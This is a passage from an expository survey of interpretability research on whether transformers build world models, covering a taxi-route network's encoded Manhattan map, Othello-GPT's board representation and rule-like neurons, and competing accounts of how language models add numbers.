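Some of the networks learned from shortest paths, either exact or with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic. The network that later turned out to contain a map learned from 91 million random walks. It has the architecture of GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream.

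This network scored almost perfectly on the usual tests. Its top choice for the next turn was nearly always legal, and 99% of its routes between unseen pairs of places were valid. A linear probe on its last layer identified the taxi's current intersection 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then generated routes between 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to draw the streets that these routes required. The algorithm drew the real street for each legal turn and invented one for each illegal turn, choosing the street that let the rest of the route continue legally for longest. About a fifth of the routes were invalid, and the resulting map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and relabelled one random turn in the same share of them, which produced a map much closer to the real one.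 But relabelling a single turn leaves the rest of the route correct, so the control reproduces isolated mistakes but not the errors of a network that no longer tracks the taxi's position.

Another test used two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. Only half of the cases passed.

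Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
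| Trained on random walks, lowest-ranked detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |
| Trained on shortest paths, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Vafa and colleagues judged their networks "very far from recovering the true street map". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that such a model could give near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

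All of this evidence except the probe came from the network's outputs. A network can produce a bad route because its map is wrong, or because it has lost track of its position on an accurate map.

### Finding the intersections

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. They averaged its residual stream over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. They decoded the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was nearest to the current state. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections in their held-out rides.

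To check that the network uses this encoding, they edited it, much as other researchers had edited Othello-GPT's encoded board. They chose two intersections, each one turn from the same destination but requiring different turns to reach it. When the taxi arrived at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction at layer 11 and added the other's. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the correct turn for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they added a random intersection's direction instead.

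### Streets, past positions and a compass

A map also needs the streets between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's final step to each intersection's average state and recovered the complete set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. This shows which turns are possible, but not where they lead.

To test where each street leads, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged state, fed in a turn and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained linear probes to predict the next intersection from the network's state on ordinary rides. On intersections left out of the training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% when the training targets were shuffled.

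The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for positions. The probes don't test whether the network uses the connections, and the insertion test, which does intervene, gives erratic results. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the insertion test's top-five score fell from 59% to 32% while the probes' accuracy rose.

TaxiGPT also keeps a record of where the taxi has been. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, decoding the current position at layer 18 was 99.8% accurate. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier moves, accuracy fell to 14.8%. It was 60.0% when they kept only the most recent earlier position, 91.7% when they kept the last six and 99.2% when they kept the last twenty. The ablation curve is gradual even though the model keeps a single running estimate, because many overlapping records of recent positions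 support that estimate.

A separate mechanism chooses among the legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in activation space, which they call the goal compass, where the angle of the state corresponds to the direction of the destination. When they set the angle by hand, the taxi followed the new direction over the next 12 moves with a median error of 18 degrees. Removing the plane cut the share of rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23% when the destination was 18 to 32 moves away, and from 100% to 68% when it was three to six moves away. At every distance, at least 99.5% of the turns were still legal. Removing a random plane had almost no effect.

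An ablation study that scored only legal turns would therefore make the compass look useless. Performance also drops less for nearby destinations, which shows that losing one mechanism can cause partial failure, since a taxi wandering by legal turns without a compass will often come across a goal a few streets away.

### 4,516 directions in 244 dimensions

Beckmann and colleagues obtained directions for 4,516 intersections. These directions must overlap because they outnumber the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions, but they are packed far more tightly than that requires. Only 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance, which is more than 18 intersections per dimension. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

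Intersections that allow the same set of turns tend to have similar directions. Grouping intersections by the turns they allow gives 104 groups, and for 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average of its own group than to the average of any other. That figure is somewhat generous, because each average includes the intersection being tested. By a stricter measure, the intersection with the most similar direction allows exactly the same turns in 61% of cases. Intersections that are close together in Manhattan also tend to have similar directions, but this effect is weaker.

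Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had found a similar pattern and treated it as a shortcoming. They studied networks trained on Othello games and on a simple task of stepping along a line. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, retrained the networks on a few labelled examples, and compared the predictions for pairs of new boards. Predictions were more similar for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. A network that used the whole board would have treated any two different boards as unrelated. They concluded that a network often recovers only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

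TaxiGPT has the same grouping, but it also has a distinct, usable direction for almost every intersection. So the grouping alone does not show that a model lacks the finer state, although this result cannot settle whether the Othello networks have it.

The grouping may be left over from an early stage of training. In the smaller network, after 1,500 updates, the intersection averages already gave the complete set of legal turns for 87% of intersections, but the decoder was reliable for only 9% of them. At that point the network had something closer to rules of thumb for types of intersection. After 300,000 updates, both figures were about 99%.

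### How the network loses its place

The random pairs used to draw the map are farther apart than those in training, with a median distance of 32 moves against 9. When Beckmann and colleagues reran this test, the network reached the goal on 81% of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%, so more than half of the failed rides included no illegal move. Of the illegal moves, 57% came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides meet both conditions.

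In this unfamiliar situation, the signal for the current position weakens. Let $W$ be the strength of the network's state along the true intersection's direction, and let $\theta$ be the angle between that direction and a wrong intersection's direction. The wrong intersection reads $W\cos\theta$ from the true signal alone, plus whatever the rest of the state contributes. It becomes the most active one if that contribution, the noise, is larger than

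$$W\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

When the network recovered from a slip, the median measured $W$ was 360 and the noise along a typical intersection's direction was about 56. For the network to mistake the true intersection for a close neighbour with $\cos\theta = 0.65$, the noise must contribute 126, a little over twice the typical amount. An almost unrelated intersection with $\cos\theta = 0.08$ needs 331, nearly six times the typical amount, so it has almost no chance of being chosen. If $W$ drops to 171, the median in the worst failures, the unrelated intersection needs only 157, and some of the thousands of candidates will reach that by chance.

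TaxiGPT's errors depend on the ratio of signal to noise, as in the interference formula for the constructed networks. In the constructed superposition network, however, all the noise came from other active features. Beckmann and colleagues found that the noise in TaxiGPT grows over a ride and varies from visit to visit, but they did not identify its source.

To produce the failure deliberately, they then took 700 long rides on which the network's top choice was still legal, limited the strength of the position signal at layer 18, and added random noise within the position dimensions. Wrong intersections became the most active, and the network chose illegal turns. The farther the wrong intersection's direction was from the true one's, the fewer legal turns the two intersections shared and the more often the network chose an illegal turn.

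A related experiment gives stronger evidence that the errors come from a map. In 400 healthy states, the position was pushed towards a particular wrong intersection. Three increasingly strong pushes made the network's top choice illegal in 18%, 42% and 48% of cases. Every one of those illegal turns was legal at the intersection targeted by the push. Pushing in a random direction produced illegal choices in at most 12% of cases. We would not expect a network with no coherent map to make errors that fit another real intersection so exactly.

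### Errors that do no harm

On random long rides, TaxiGPT decoded to the wrong intersection at 1.5% of steps, and 68% of these slips were corrected within five moves. Most slips never led to an illegal move. In the typical harmless slip, the wrong intersection allowed all the same turns as the true one, so the taxi could still move legally, and the record of earlier positions could correct the mistake.

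Grouping intersections by their legal turns therefore makes the decline gentler. Mild damage mostly confuses intersections that allow the same turns, and only severe damage confuses those that allow different turns. A curve of legal moves would stay near the top while the encoded position became unreliable, understating the damage to the map.

The failures were also concentrated on long rides with distant goals. A set of rules that covered only familiar routes would fail in the same places, so the pattern of failures could not have identified the cause. The cause could be identified from the activations, because the position signal in them had weakened and editing that signal changed the outcome.

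### Repairing the position signal

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the network's state just before each one. They then removed the noise in the position dimensions while keeping the true signal, and measured what fraction of the probability on illegal turns disappeared.

| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A related wrong intersection was most active | 25% | 80% |
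| The true intersection was most active, but others added illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| An almost unrelated intersection was most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop was also active | 16% | 74% |

In failures where the signal for an unrelated intersection dominated, strengthening the true signal worked better than removing the noise and cut the probability of illegal moves by 75%. The same kinds of failure appeared under forced detours, where random edits of the same size cut that probability by at most 9%.

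They also added the correct intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move. The share of random long rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. Success under detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures, even though the repair gives the network the taxi's position. A lost position explains most of the illegal moves on long rides but leaves much of the detour failure unexplained, including the rides that stopped in the wrong place.

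The test that compares two routes to the same place had suggested that TaxiGPT does not treat them as equivalent. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the correct position at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, 98% of the pairs passed with the destination up to four moves away, but only 17% passed with it more than 60 moves away. A pair fails if a single turn in any of 30 continuations falls below the 1% threshold, so continuations to distant destinations give it thousands of chances to fail. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 results had hinted at this, since the random-walk network scored 100% when they compared continuations of one move.

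Better behaviour also doesn't require a better map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With random detours at 75% of turns, an ordinary network completed 85% of rides. One that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%, and its reconstructed map had only sparse, mostly local errors. Beckmann and colleagues compared these networks with TaxiGPT and found that the intersections were about equally easy to decode in all three, and that the position edit worked best in TaxiGPT. But the smaller networks lost the taxi's position less often, at 0.56% and 0.24% of steps.

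### Neuron removal and other training data

Beckmann and colleagues removed whole groups of directions that they had already identified, and they weakened the position signal by chosen amounts. They did not remove neurons in random order, so TaxiGPT has no ablation curve of the usual kind. Random neuron removal should produce a gradual decline if each intersection's direction is spread over many neurons, but they do not report how the 244 dimensions line up with individual neurons. Random removal would also damage the compass and the final step that favours legal turns, so the curve would combine these losses.

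A network can have a map in its activations and still use simple rules to act on it. TaxiGPT raises the scores of the turns that are legal at the active intersection, which amounts to a table with thousands of entries. It still counts as having a world model because a single encoded position selects the entry, and changing that position changes the turn.

The result does not hold for the networks trained on shortest paths. In the network trained on exact shortest paths, the decoder was reliable for 12.7% of intersections, and the position edit worked in most test scenes for only 14.9%. The network trained with imitated traffic had similar figures. The method may be partly responsible for these low figures. A trained probe decoded positions in the exact-path network with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the averages, but edits along the probe's directions worked less well. Both networks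 still had a working goal compass, so they had learned which way to head without a usable map of most intersections.

In the detour table, the performance of the network with the accurate map, which was trained on random walks, declines gradually, while that of the network trained on shortest paths drops sharply at once. The usual reading of ablation curves would predict the opposite. However, the training data alone could account for much of the difference, because random walks contain many detours and shortest paths contain none.

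## How Othello-GPT builds a board from many local rules

There is direct evidence in Othello-GPT for both a distributed world model and an ensemble of heuristics. Researchers can read the whole board from its activations and change its moves by editing that representation. They have also found hundreds of neurons that each behave like a small rule about a few squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, the games show which moves are legal but not which are good. The model's top choice is illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.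 That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

All of this applies only to the version trained on random games. A version trained on championship games chose illegal moves 5% of the time. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues forced both versions to make unexpected legal moves, as they had done with the taxi networks. The random-game version kept playing almost perfectly, but the championship version failed at once.

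### Reading the board and rewriting it

Li and colleagues first trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20% of the labels wrong, while more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. With those labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

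That figure needs a baseline, because a simple method could also score well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built one from a summary of who had played on each square and when, ignoring every change of colour. It got 81% of squares right. A linear probe on the network's activations got 99% right, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network must be tracking flips. The linear black-and-white probe got about 75%, which is worse than the baseline.

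Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by editing it. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the mover's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc instead reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' earlier editing method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have been recalling a familiar position.

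Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) report in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that editing several squares at once also works, although they chose the best edit strength separately for each test case. They also found that the encoding has shared parts. Their probe learned one vector per square, one per state (mine, yours or empty) and a single map for combining them. It matched the accuracy of 192 separately trained directions with little more than half as many parameters. The combined code fits in 104 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so the squares don't have to crowd together as the intersections of Manhattan did.

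Other networks learn the board as well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all recovered the board's layout.

### Neurons that recognise a legal line

In 2024 a team of interpretability researchers studied how Othello-GPT computes the board from the list of moves, and how it then computes the legal moves from the board. They found clearer answers about how it computes the legal moves.

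Each straight line that can make a move legal counts as a pattern. A corner square has 18, because lines can leave it in three directions and cross one to six enemy discs. The team counted 1,036 patterns on the whole board.

They then counted each neuron as on when its activity exceeded a threshold, and looked for neurons that were on exactly when the board contained one of a small group of patterns, all of which made the same move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0) covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% when the cutoff was lowered to 0.9.

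The neurons' coverage may be higher than 75.2%. Counting the patterns square by square gives 1,036 only if the count includes 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever move because the game starts with discs on them. Without those, there are 960. If the team calculated its percentage from the larger total, the neurons cover about 81% of the patterns that can occur.

The team also removed pattern neurons one at a time, in positions where one of the neuron's patterns was present. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average. The network divides its probability about equally among the legal moves, so if there are ten, each gets about 10%, and the loss is roughly a seventh of that. The other squares changed by only 0.03 points on average, but this is weak evidence of precise targeting because the probabilities have to add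 up to 1. If one square loses 1.5 points, the other 59 must gain 0.025 each on average, whatever the neuron does.

Removing a pattern neuron in the final layer had the opposite effect, raising the probability of its move by about 15 points. The team suggested that these neurons lower the scores of legal moves to even them out, since all legal moves are equally likely in the training data. Randomly removing neurons of both kinds can therefore change the output less than removing either kind alone.

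### Decision trees and a control

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search for such neurons and added the control that the earlier ablations lacked. Two of them had worked on the 2024 project. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as "is E2 mine?", to predict its activity from the board, the latest move and the discs that move had flipped. Each path through a tree had at most four questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or make sense only in groups.

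Then they chose two different lines for each square, one diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which would make a move there legal. They removed the neurons whose trees responded to one line and looked at positions where only that line made the move legal, and at positions where only the other line did. Removing the neurons should have done little harm in the second set. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

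| Effect of removing the neurons | Targeted line | Control line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in its probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Cases where it kept less than 10% of its probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it kept less than 1% of its probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on legal moves afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The neurons do serve particular lines, but the strength of the evidence depends on the measure. The targeted effect is ten times the control effect in the fourth row but only twice in the second. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after getting weaker results there. Including them lowers the tenfold ratio to about four. In roughly two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network also support it.

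The last row, which an ablation curve would normally plot, hardly changes because legal moves start with a large lead. In one of their examples, removing the neurons lowered a legal move's score from 8.6 to 4.0, but illegal moves scored only about 2.2. The network still counted as correct even though it had lost most of its lead on that move.

Singh and colleagues also replaced whole sets of neurons with the outputs of their trees, and accuracy stayed high. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their averages, made accuracy drop sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. Replacement is more informative than removal because it shows that a short rule can replace a neuron. The test is weaker in the early layers, because the trees take the true board as input and so supply information that the network is still computing. This matters much less in layers 5 and 6, where the network has already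 computed nearly all of the board.

### From moves to discs

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) broke each layer's output into separate features, which show roughly the order in which Othello-GPT works. Features in the early layers describe the latest move and what it flips, such as "a move at C1 that flips the disc to its right". Features in the middle layers describe the state of single squares, and features in the neurons of layer 5 mark legal moves.

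Working out which squares are empty is easy, because a square never becomes empty again once played on. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares have appeared in the list of moves. After that step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

Colour is harder, since a disc can flip many times. The 2024 team worked out one rule in detail. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The rule applies whether or not the line ends in one of the player's own discs, so it sometimes marks discs as flipped when they were not. Later layers correct the mistake. The team also saw the probed state of single squares swing back and forth from layer to layer, as it would if many unreliable rules were adding up. Their best guess was that the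 whole algorithm is a bag of independent heuristics, but they said they could not rule out that the network also learned a succinct algorithm.

A later student project tested one version of the idea and could not confirm it. It defined a flipping rule by the disc that closes the line, the direction and the number of discs flipped, and sorted neurons by the rules they seemed to follow. At each move, it fixed every neuron at its average except those whose rules applied. If those neurons compute the flips, fixing the others should have preserved the flips. In most layers, the flips were preserved no better than when every neuron was fixed. The later layers did better, but so many neurons there matched a rule that the test left most of them unfixed. The student took this as mild evidence against neurons acting as readable rules, but noted that the test covered only one set of rules and that the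 code might contain a bug. The result also doesn't favour any particular alternative, and groups of neurons could still carry out the same rules jointly.

The project had more success with attention. Many heads attend only to the mover's own earlier moves or only to the opponent's, and they seem to copy each disc's colour from the estimates made at those moves. They give more weight to moves at which the disc flipped and less to distant ones. This account agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of discs, and on up to 97% for some layers and positions. Singh and colleagues point out that such copying isn't rule-based, so the board seems to come from a mixture of local rules and averages over earlier estimates.

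### Why the finished board arrives too late

A transformer can't easily follow a game as a person does, by keeping one board and changing it after each move. When layer 3 processes move 20, the only information it can use from earlier moves is what layers 0 to 2 produced. Suppose the board for each move is complete after layer 5. The first layer that can use the finished board for move 19 is then layer 6, but by that point the network has already finished the board for move 20. Nanda and colleagues note that applying the flips one move after another would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, while Othello-GPT has eight.

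The network therefore has to work from partly computed boards. A component that decides exactly which discs flip would need their previous owners as input, and those depend on its own earlier outputs. Under this constraint, the natural solution may be rules that are probably right, followed by layers that fix the errors. This is plausible but unproven, since no one has shown that a shorter method wouldn't fit in eight layers. A network this large also has enough capacity for many separate rules, and the 2024 team wondered whether a smaller one would have to find a more compact method.

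If the argument is right, finding local rules in a network is weak evidence for or against a world model, because the network would need such rules to build one. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues cited the rule neurons, together with similar findings about arithmetic, as evidence of heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". But in Othello-GPT, many local rules, some of them unreliable, turn the moves into a board, which the network then uses to find legal moves.

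Vafa and colleagues' evidence also fits this picture. They retrained networks to output the board and found that predicted boards with wrong squares often still had the right set of legal moves. That would happen if the network had no proper internal board, or if it had one and the errors fell on discs that don't affect which moves are legal.

Each pattern in the second stage always makes a move legal, so these rules aren't heuristics in the usual sense. A programmer could write a correct legality check as a list of 960 cases. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a Sudoku network, where local constraint checkers operate on an encoded grid.

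The two-stage picture breaks down late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and does so more often towards the end. The trend held when they counted a board as complete as long as the relevant squares were right. Board edits still worked in the second half of the game, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board alongside the simpler rules that Nanda and colleagues suspected. The network is also least reliable late in the game, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics*. The probability it gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

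### A gradual decline from either stage

A simple model shows how damage to each stage would show up in the network's output. In this model, 1,000 rules vote on the state of each square, and once the board is complete, another 1,000 vote on whether each move is legal. Every rule is right 57.8% of the time with independent errors, like the rules of the constructed voting network. Because the shortest legal line has three squares, the model assumes that the verdict on a move is wrong whenever the network gets any of three squares wrong. The table shows the effect of removing rules at random from one stage while leaving the other intact.

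| Rules removed | Wrong verdicts, board-building rules removed | Squares misread | Wrong verdicts, move-finding rules removed | Squares misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.02% | almost none |
| 75% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 90% | 16% | 5.7% | 5.7% | almost none |
| 95% | 35% | 13% | 13% | almost none |

Both curves of wrong verdicts rise smoothly. The first is steeper, but the second would be just as steep if the second stage had fewer or less accurate rules. The verdicts alone can't show which stage was damaged, or that there was a complete board between the two. A board probe would, since damage to the first stage makes the squares unreadable, while damage to the second leaves them readable.

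In the real network, later layers would flatten the curves further by repairing damage. When Li and colleagues changed one disc at a single layer, the next layer changed it back, and the edit held only when they repeated it at the later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggested that information left over from earlier layers or the Hydra effect might be why. The copying heads offer a more specific explanation. The edits changed the board estimate only at the latest move, so these heads could copy the old state back from the estimates at earlier moves.

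These backups seem to lie in other layers and at other moves, rather than being duplicates in the same place. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that encode each square after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three states, compared with 99.4% before the removal. The test can't detect copies that a linear probe would miss.

The student project found one such route. It deleted what layers 1 to 6 had added to the running state at the last step, keeping only the first layer's state and what the final attention layer brought in. The rate of illegal top choices rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, so the network still almost always chose legal moves without the direct path from six of its eight layers.

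## Addition in language models by heuristic neurons or a number helix

In Othello-GPT, neurons that look like rules take their input from a board state computed by earlier layers. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything comparable when they add two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and add by rotation, much as small networks do modular addition. Both studies examined addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each also examined an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so their conclusions concern largely the same networks.

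### Tracing arithmetic to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in each of the four basic operations and kept only those it answered correctly. To find the parts that matter, they replaced the activity of one attention head or one block of neurons at a time with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much probability the model shifted from the right answer towards the other prompt's answer.

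Few attention heads had much effect, and six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, with twenty for multiplication. The heads shared by all four operations copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where blocks of neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. When everything outside this circuit was set to its average, the circuit recovered 96% of the difference in the right answer's score between a fully averaged-out model and the intact one.

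Next they patched single neurons. For each operation, they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 in total and about 1.5% of each layer, and replaced the activations of the other neurons in those layers with their averages. The model preserved nearly all of this performance. About 45% of the neurons that mattered for one operation mattered only for that operation.

### Sorting neurons into rules

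Many of these neurons show a simple pattern when plotted against the two numbers in the prompt. One in layer 24 is most active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of those same numbers. Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number in the problem, or the answer, lies in an interval | answer between 150 and 180 |
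| Remainder | it leaves a certain remainder | first number leaves 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | it has certain digits in certain places | answer ends in 64 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers in the problem are equal | raises the score of 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | the answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

A program labeled each neuron with the rules it matched. To test the rule "the answer ends in 4", for instance, the program compared all $k$ prompts that fit the rule with the $k$ prompts on which the neuron contributed most to the right answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron received that label. Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% received at least one label.

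That figure is somewhat generous because each neuron was tested against many rules. The remainder rules alone cover every possible remainder for eleven divisors, which makes 83 rules for a number in the problem and 83 for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues also had no true labels to check against, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating the program's errors by hand.

### Removing neurons by rule and by prompt

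To check that the labelled neurons cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for each rule to zero, one rule at a time. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally fell less on the others. They gave two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse: some neurons miss prompts that their rule covers, and several unrelated rules support each answer.

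In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons that best fitted the rules matching a given prompt. For "26 + 38 =", those rules would include "the answer is even", "the answer ends in 4" and "the answer lies between 50 and 80". Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy near zero. The same happened at earlier training checkpoints, back to step 23,000 of 143,000.

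These experiments are better evidence than a gentle ablation curve because they predicted which prompts would lose accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that each rule slightly raises the right answer's score and that together the rules make it the highest.

### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way a model stores a single number. They ran GPT-J on the numbers up to about 360 and took a Fourier transform of the residual stream after the first layer. It had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, so parts of the state repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Among numbers below 100, another part rises steadily with the number. They therefore modelled the state for a number $a$ as

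$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ holds one direction in activation space for each of the nine entries. With one period, the state would trace an ordinary helix, circling as it climbs. With four, it goes round four circles at once.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the peak at period 2 disappeared when they added one more number to the analysis.

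To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a problem such as 51 + 38 and replaced the state at the first number with the helix formula's value for another number, such as 26. They then measured how much the score of 64, the answer to 26 + 38, rose. For comparison, they also inserted the real state for 26, a polynomial fit, and the part of the real state that lies along nine principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. The table shows the average rise at the best layer.

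| Task | Real state | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real state. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. One fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix did worse than PCA on the division, multiplication and equation tasks, so those tasks seem to use something in the state that the helix doesn't capture.

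Removing the helix directions from the state did about as much harm as removing the whole state, so the model evidently needs those directions for addition. The result is weaker evidence for the helical shape, because removing any small set of directions that held most of the information about the number would have the same effect.

A helix for the sum $a+b$ also described the state at the final position well, in some layers better than PCA with 27 directions. In GPT-J, neuron blocks 14 to 18 mostly build this sum helix, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

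Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, with the rest set to their averages, were enough to answer 80% of prompts. This is nearly the same measurement as Nikankin and colleagues' 200 neurons per layer, and it fits both papers' conclusions.

### One neuron's part in 26 + 38

On a dial with ten marks, 26 is at mark 6 and 38 is at mark 8. Adding the two turns gives 14 marks, so the pointer stops at 4. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer reads this period-10 part of the helix for the sum $s$, and that its activity is

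$$\max\!\left(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(s-4)}{10} - 0.81\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if $s$ ends in 4, 0.809 if it ends in 3 or 5, and lower for every other digit, so the neuron fires only when $s$ ends in 4. If its output weights raise the scores of numbers ending in 4, its activity plot exactly matches the heuristic "the answer ends in 4", and the sorting program would give it that label. Without the threshold of 0.81, the neuron would also fire for sums ending in 3 and 5, at 81% of full strength, but it would get the same label because the program uses only the prompts that activate the neuron most strongly.

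A neuron that reads the period-2 circle looks like an odd-or-even rule, and one that reads the period-5 circle looks like a remainder rule. A neuron that reads the period-100 circle responds to a band of neighbouring sums that recurs every hundred. Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B that behaves much like this. The numbers it raises most include 63, 163, 164, 363 and 464, and the program labelled it a detector of answers ending in 64.

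To see how the circles work together, suppose as a simplification that each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of the candidate's angle from 64, as in modular addition, and that all four circles count equally.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total | Total without period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 54 or 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 | 2.81 |
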